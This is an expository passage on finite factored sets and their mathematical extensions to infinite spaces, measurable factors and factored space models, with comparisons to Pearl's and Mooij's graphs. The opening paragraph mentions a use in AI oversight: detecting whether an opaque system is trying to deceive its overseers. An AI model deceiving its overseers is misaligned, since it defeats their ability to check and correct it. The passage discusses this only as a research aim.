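Garrabrant later tried to connect finite factored sets more directly to AI oversight. An opaque system's output may leave out details of the computation that matter to us, such as whether the system is trying to deceive us. Garrabrant wanted the system to add notes until the output and notes together screened off their own history from everything we care about. A reader replied that a complete record of the computation would meet this standard, yet nobody would know which function of the record revealed deception. Garrabrant agreed, and said that our understanding of the output must screen off the history.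 This states the goal better but doesn't explain how to gain that understanding, which is the difficult part.

### Observation, the use Garrabrant intended

Koen Holtman, who was studying how machine learning agents represent themselves, sympathized with the attempt to look beyond Pearl but advised Garrabrant not to rebuild all of Pearl's machinery. Garrabrant's plans were narrower than that. He told Filan that he did not expect to work with probability very much in the future. He wanted to use factored sets, without data, where he would otherwise have drawn a causal graph of an agent. The objections about coincidences and sample sizes do not apply to this use, because the modeler chooses the factors instead of inferring them.

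His definition of observation is the clearest example. Let A be the agent's choice, E an event, and W a description of everything the agent cares about. A observes E if two conditions hold:

- A is orthogonal to whether E happens.
- Given that E does not happen, A is orthogonal to W.

The agent can then choose as if E were true, because its choice cannot affect whether E is true and makes no difference if E is false. For example, let A be a person's decision about whether to carry an umbrella if it rains, and let E be rain. The decision does not affect the weather, and it changes nothing on a dry day, so A observes E. The person can therefore decide by thinking only about rainy days.

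Two puzzles from decision theory each break one of the conditions. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor fills a large box with money only if it predicts that an agent who sees the box full will take it and leave a smaller prize behind. The agent can see that the box is full, but its choice affects whether it is, so the first condition fails. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. On heads, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent's choice doesn't affect the coin, but it does affect what the agent receives on heads. The second condition therefore fails, and the agent does not observe tails in Garrabrant's sense even while looking at the coin.

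Garrabrant defined subagents in a similar way. If C is the choice of one team member, D is the team's official output and W is the world, C is a subagent of D when C is orthogonal to W given D. Once we know what the team did, we learn nothing more about the world from the member's choice. Filan found it strange that C and W could swap places in this definition, which would make the world a subagent of the team. Garrabrant saw no good reason to forbid this, because he didn't want to decide in advance which variables count as agents.

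These definitions are short and precise, and they require no theory of belief. But in both puzzles the modeler must already know what the predictor's behavior depends on, so the definitions are more useful for organizing an analysis than for discovering anything. Sometimes Garrabrant thought such work would not help reduce the risks from AI and that he should do something else. At other times he found that more practical questions, such as how to build a system that does not plan far ahead, depended on the same unclear ideas about time and where an agent ends and its environment begins.

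He also told Filan that he still pictured a causal graph when working through one of his own examples, and that he found conditional orthogonality harder to visualize than d-separation. He called this a bad sign, but not a strong one, because the theory was new. In January 2023, when the theory was more than a year and a half old, Habryka reported that he too kept going back to Pearl's diagrams.

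## How other researchers extended the mathematics

Garrabrant's definitions and his fundamental theorem cover only finite sets. Height and pressure vary continuously, so a finite factored set can represent them only as rounded values. Garrabrant also hoped to use the theory for continuous time and eventually for physics. It seemed suited to continuous time, where no moment comes immediately before another, because its "before" works like ancestry and needs no direct causes. But such a model would need infinitely many factors.

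With infinitely many factors, a history may not exist. Suppose the factors are an infinite sequence of bits, and we ask whether only finitely many of them are 1. Changing finitely many bits cannot change the answer, so any set of bits that determines the answer still does so after we remove one of them. There is therefore no smallest such set. If we define the history as the intersection of all such sets, it is empty, so the question is orthogonal to itself even though it has two possible answers. Garrabrant thought this might be desirable. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, when the bits are independent, the answer to such a question is "yes" with probability 0 or 1, and any event with probability 0 or 1 is independent of itself.

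The fundamental theorem fails in his other example, which considers whether every bit is 0 and whether every bit is 1. Both answers depend on all the bits, so their histories overlap and they are not orthogonal. But when the bits are independent, at least one of the all-0 and all-1 sequences has probability zero, because the chance of a 1 cannot approach both 0 and 1 as the sequence goes on. An event with probability zero is independent of every event, so the two answers are independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent.

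### Restricting the variables

Diffractor (2021), in *Countably Factored Spaces*, avoided both problems by limiting which variables count. The outcomes must form a compact metrizable space, which is roughly a space with a notion of distance that finitely many patches can cover, however small the patches are. The numbers from 0 to 1 form such a space, as do the infinite sequences of bits. Variables must in effect be continuous functions of the outcome, and evidence must be a closed set, one that contains all its limits.

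If the first *n* bits of the sequence of all 0s are changed to 1, the result has finitely many 1s for every *n*. But as *n* grows, it approaches the sequence of all 1s, which has infinitely many. Diffractor's restriction rules out variables whose value changes in the limit like this. It follows that the intersection of all the sufficient sets is itself sufficient, so every permitted variable has a history again.

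Diffractor also proved that a space of this kind has at most countably many non-trivial factors, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. A commenter noted that this still allows something like continuous time. For example, we could give every fraction its own factor and let the state at each time depend on all the factors up to that time, so that there is always another state between any two.

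The restriction rules out even simple variables. If the outcome is a temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, the temperature itself is a permitted variable, but "Is it above 20?" is not, because the answer jumps at 20. The only permitted yes-or-no questions about the temperature are those with the same answer at every temperature, so the theory cannot describe a thermostat that switches on at a threshold. For infinite sequences of bits, the permitted yes-or-no questions are those that can be answered from a finite number of bits.

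Diffractor proved that orthogonal variables are independent, which is only half of the fundamental theorem. Garrabrant proved the other half by factoring polynomials, but in the infinite case Diffractor ended up with uncountably many terms, each a product of infinitely many variables. Diffractor thought the missing half was probably true and invited others to prove it. Without it, someone who knows the factors can predict which variables are independent, but has no general justification for inferring factors from independences.

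Diffractor reported that Filan had meanwhile extended all the results to countable sets, including both halves of the theorem. The LessWrong user TurnTrout supplied essential pieces of the harder half. Filan's version needs no restriction on the variables, but a countable set can have only finitely many non-trivial factors. His version can handle a count with no upper limit, such as the number of emails somebody receives, but not a continuous quantity.

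### Functions in place of partitions

Mayer began with the finite theory. His post *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* (2023) presents his bachelor's thesis, in which he starts with the factors, multiplies them to get the set of outcomes, and treats each variable as a function on that product. Mayer found this approach more natural, and it shortened some proofs. Christiano had wanted much the same presentation in 2021.

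The thesis also contains the decidability proof that Mayer was writing up in January 2023, so the question Garrabrant left open has a published answer. An algorithm can always settle the problem in the finite case, but the proof doesn't show how long that would take.

Mayer also extended Garrabrant's XOR examples of inference to groups, which are sets with an operation like addition on a clock face. If X is an hour, Z is a number of hours to add and Y is the resulting hour, any two of them determine the third. The proof that X comes before Y in Wache's table used only this property of XOR, so it also works for the clock, provided X and Z are independent.

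The thesis also connects the theory more closely to Pearl's. Mayer converted causal graphs into products of factors and proved that d-separation in the graph is equivalent to conditional orthogonality in the product. He then defined interventions on these products and showed that they give the same probabilities as Pearl's. This answers van Merwijk's question about "do" better than the reply he received in 2022, though Mayer showed this for products built from a causal graph.

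### Ignoring events of probability zero

The thesis covered continuous quantities only when there was no evidence to take into account. In October 2023, Mayer posted a counterexample that shows why evidence is harder to handle. In a finite set, some factors can vary independently of the rest exactly when the evidence consists of one condition on those factors and a separate condition on the others. This test fails in Mayer's infinite example, where it would classify two variables as orthogonal given a third even though they are not always independent given the third. He also showed that there is no smallest history in this example.

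He fixed this by deciding in advance which events have probability zero and then ignoring them. Suppose we observe a continuous quantity Z, and X also depends on some factor whatever value Z takes. Any single value of Z has probability zero, so we could leave the factor out of the history at that value without affecting any probability. We could do the same at any other value, but we couldn't do it at every value at once, so no history is the smallest at every value of Z. If we treat two histories as the same when they differ only on a set of probability zero, a smallest one can exist.

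The post with the counterexample already promised a history defined this way, and Mayer published the definition three days later, so the counterexample seems to have shaped it. He still assumed finitely many factors, but each could be continuous. Variables could now jump, which makes the thermostat example relevant again.

Mayer's post *The Fundamental Theorem for Measurable Factor Spaces* followed in November. One reader suggested that he name a concrete problem that the new theorem solved and the old one could not. In comments on LessWrong, Mayer gave the example of data points that lie almost exactly on a diagonal line, from which one might want to infer a continuous variable. He also said that the world is probably infinite in some respects, and that he wanted a guarantee that enough data would still bring us close to the truth. That is a good reason to want the theory, but such a guarantee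 would also have to cover finite samples, and the fundamental theorem is about exact probabilities.

*A Theory of Structural Independence* (December 2024) is Mayer's most general version. It starts from a family of independent random quantities, U, and a probability distribution, P. An independence is structural if it holds in every distribution that keeps the members of U independent and gives probability zero to everything that has probability zero under P. Mayer proved that X and Y are structurally independent given Z exactly when their histories given Z share no members, except on a set of probability zero.

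Ignoring such sets also removes the problem in Garrabrant's example of all 0s and all 1s. At least one of those sequences has probability zero under P, so the answer to one of the questions is effectively constant. Nothing is needed to determine that answer, so its history is empty. However, the modeler has to choose which events are impossible before any inference begins.

Mayer used this theory to restate Garrabrant's inference of time in Pearl's terms. When a reader asked what "causal direction" meant in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, he explained that if a structural equation model makes V1 structurally independent of Z, as with X and Z in Wache's table, then V1 is an ancestor of V2 in the model's graph. This conclusion is about causation as well as time. But it requires ruling out hidden variables that V1 copies exactly, which Wache's argument about hidden causes had not done.

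### Factored space models

Garrabrant, Mayer, Wache and three co-authors restated the finite theory in the same month under the name "factored space models". They wanted one model to describe the world both in detail and in summary, which causal graphs generally cannot do when the summary is a function of the details.

Their example has many variables, the mean of those variables, and a noisy effect of the mean. These could be the energies of the molecules in a gas, their average, and a thermometer that responds to the average with some error. The obvious graph has arrows from the energies to the average and from the average to the thermometer. It correctly implies that once we know the average, learning the individual energies doesn't help us predict the reading. But once we know all the energies, learning the average doesn't help either, because we can already calculate it. The graph does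 not imply this second independence.

No causal graph on these variables is faithful. Two nodes connected by an arrow are never d-separated, so a faithful graph cannot have an arrow between two variables that are independent given others. That excludes an arrow between the thermometer and any molecule, since they are independent given the average. It also excludes an arrow between the thermometer and the average, since they are independent given all the energies. The thermometer is then connected to nothing, so the graph wrongly implies that its reading is independent of the gas.

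The difficulty comes from a rule called the intersection axiom. Under this axiom, if Y is independent of X once we know M, and independent of M once we know X, then Y is independent of X and M together. The axiom holds for probabilities when every combination of values is possible, and it always holds for d-separation, even if we add hidden nodes to the graph. In the gas, the energies fix the average, so many combinations are impossible and the axiom gives the wrong answer. A theory meant to include both details and summaries therefore has to drop the axiom.

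Factored space models use the same presentation as Mayer's thesis and keep Garrabrant's definition of history given an event. They restate the requirement that the factors in the history vary independently of the others in a form that is easier to picture. The event must split as a product, with one condition on those factors and a separate one on the rest. With two dice, for example, the event "both dice show at least 5" splits into a condition on each die, so given this event, the history of the first die contains only that die. The event "the total is 7" does not split, because it includes a 1 followed by a 6 and a 6 followed by a 1, but not two 1s. Given this event, the history of each die contains both dice.

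For the gas, the factors are the energies of the molecules and the thermometer's error. Once we know the average, only the error affects the reading, so the reading's history contains only the error and shares no factors with the histories of the energies. Once we know all the energies, the average is constant and its history is empty. The model therefore contains both independences. With no evidence, the histories of the average and the reading both contain every energy, so they are not independent.

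The paper's main theorem restates Garrabrant's fundamental theorem in this language. Orthogonality, which the paper calls structural independence, is equivalent to independence in every distribution that factorizes over the space. This generalizes the classical theorem that two variables in a causal graph are d-separated exactly when they are independent in every distribution that fits the graph.

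To get from one theorem to the other, we can turn any causal graph into a factored space by giving each node one factor for every setting of its parents. Each factor contains the value that the node would take in that setting. Shah's three factors for rain and the wet sidewalk are an example. If the chance of a wet sidewalk is 90% with rain and 10% without, we give those chances to the two sidewalk factors, and the space reproduces the graph's probabilities. We can do this for every distribution that fits the graph, so the conversion preserves all the independences that the graph implies. It also preserves ancestry, because a node's history contains its own factors and those of all its ancestors.

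The converted models can be very large. A chain of three yes-or-no variables needs five factors, which produce a set of 32 elements to represent eight observable outcomes. A single node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 factors of its own. For a system without deterministic relationships, the graph is usually more convenient.

The LessWrong user J Bostock wrote two posts in January and February 2024 on converting factored sets into Bayes nets, the kind of graph Pearl uses. The gas example shows that no such conversion can always preserve every independence among the variables, at least if we read the graph using ordinary d-separation.

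### Other ways to handle determinism

Graphs can capture more independences with a different rule for reading them. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, draws separate nodes for variables and for the equations that relate them. His rule, B-separation, builds on a 1990 version of d-separation that accounts for deterministic relationships. If every input to an equation is known, the rule treats the output as known too. Both independences in the gas example follow from this rule. The claim that no causal graph can represent the gas faithfully therefore depends on using ordinary d-separation.

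Mooij's main example is a bathtub whose water level has settled. It has three equations:

1. The outflow equals the inflow.
2. The outflow equals the area of the drain times the square root of the pressure.
3. The pressure equals gravity times the depth.

The inflow, the drain area and gravity come from outside the system. The economist Herbert Simon's 1953 algorithm finds an order for solving the equations, here outflow, then pressure, then depth. Factored sets give the same order. Mooij assumes that the outside quantities can vary independently, so they can serve as factors, and every other variable is a function of them. The history of the outflow contains only the inflow, the history of the pressure adds the drain area, and the history of the depth adds gravity. In both theories the depth comes last, even though the weight of the water produces the pressure.

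The theories differ when somebody intervenes. If we hold the depth at *d*, the result depends on which equation the intervention replaces, and Mooij's notation specifies that equation. In the table, *I* is the inflow, *K* is the drain area and *g* is gravity.

| Equation replaced by "depth = *d*" | Outflow | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Outflow equals inflow | *K*√(*gd*) | *gd* |
| Outflow depends on drain and pressure | *I* | *gd* |
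| Pressure depends on depth | *I* | *I*²/*K*² |

Keeping the depth constant by pouring water in or bailing it out breaks the first equation, while doing so by adjusting a valve in the drain breaks the second. Pearl's "do" cannot distinguish these actions, because it specifies only the variable and its new value. A factored set built from the three outside quantities cannot distinguish them either, because it records how each variable depends on those quantities but not which equations produced that dependence. Garrabrant had accepted a loss of this kind in 2021. Mooij's models are more useful here for an engineer.

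Factored sets have an advantage when an equation can be solved backward. Suppose the noisy channel, where Y is X XOR Z, also has a sensor that measures the noise bit Z imperfectly. Anyone who knows X and Y can calculate Z, so the sensor adds no information. A factored set captures this independence because Z is constant once X and Y are known. Mooij's rule misses it because the rule works only from inputs to outputs, and Z is an input. His graph shows which variables appear in an equation but not the equation itself. The graph is therefore easier to draw when we know little about the system, but it leaves out independences that depend on the exact function.

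Researchers who study causal abstraction also want to connect detailed and coarse descriptions, but they do it by comparing interventions. Roughly, a coarse model is a good abstraction if changing something in it has the same result as making the matching change in the detailed model and then summarizing the outcome. For example, if a thermometer responds only to the average energy of a gas, every way of raising that average by 1% has the same effect on the reading. If the thermometer responds more strongly to nearby molecules, the effect depends on which molecules we heat, so the average is no longer an adequate summary. We can see the same problem in a factored space model without intervening, because this thermometer's reading depends on the individual energies even when we know the average.
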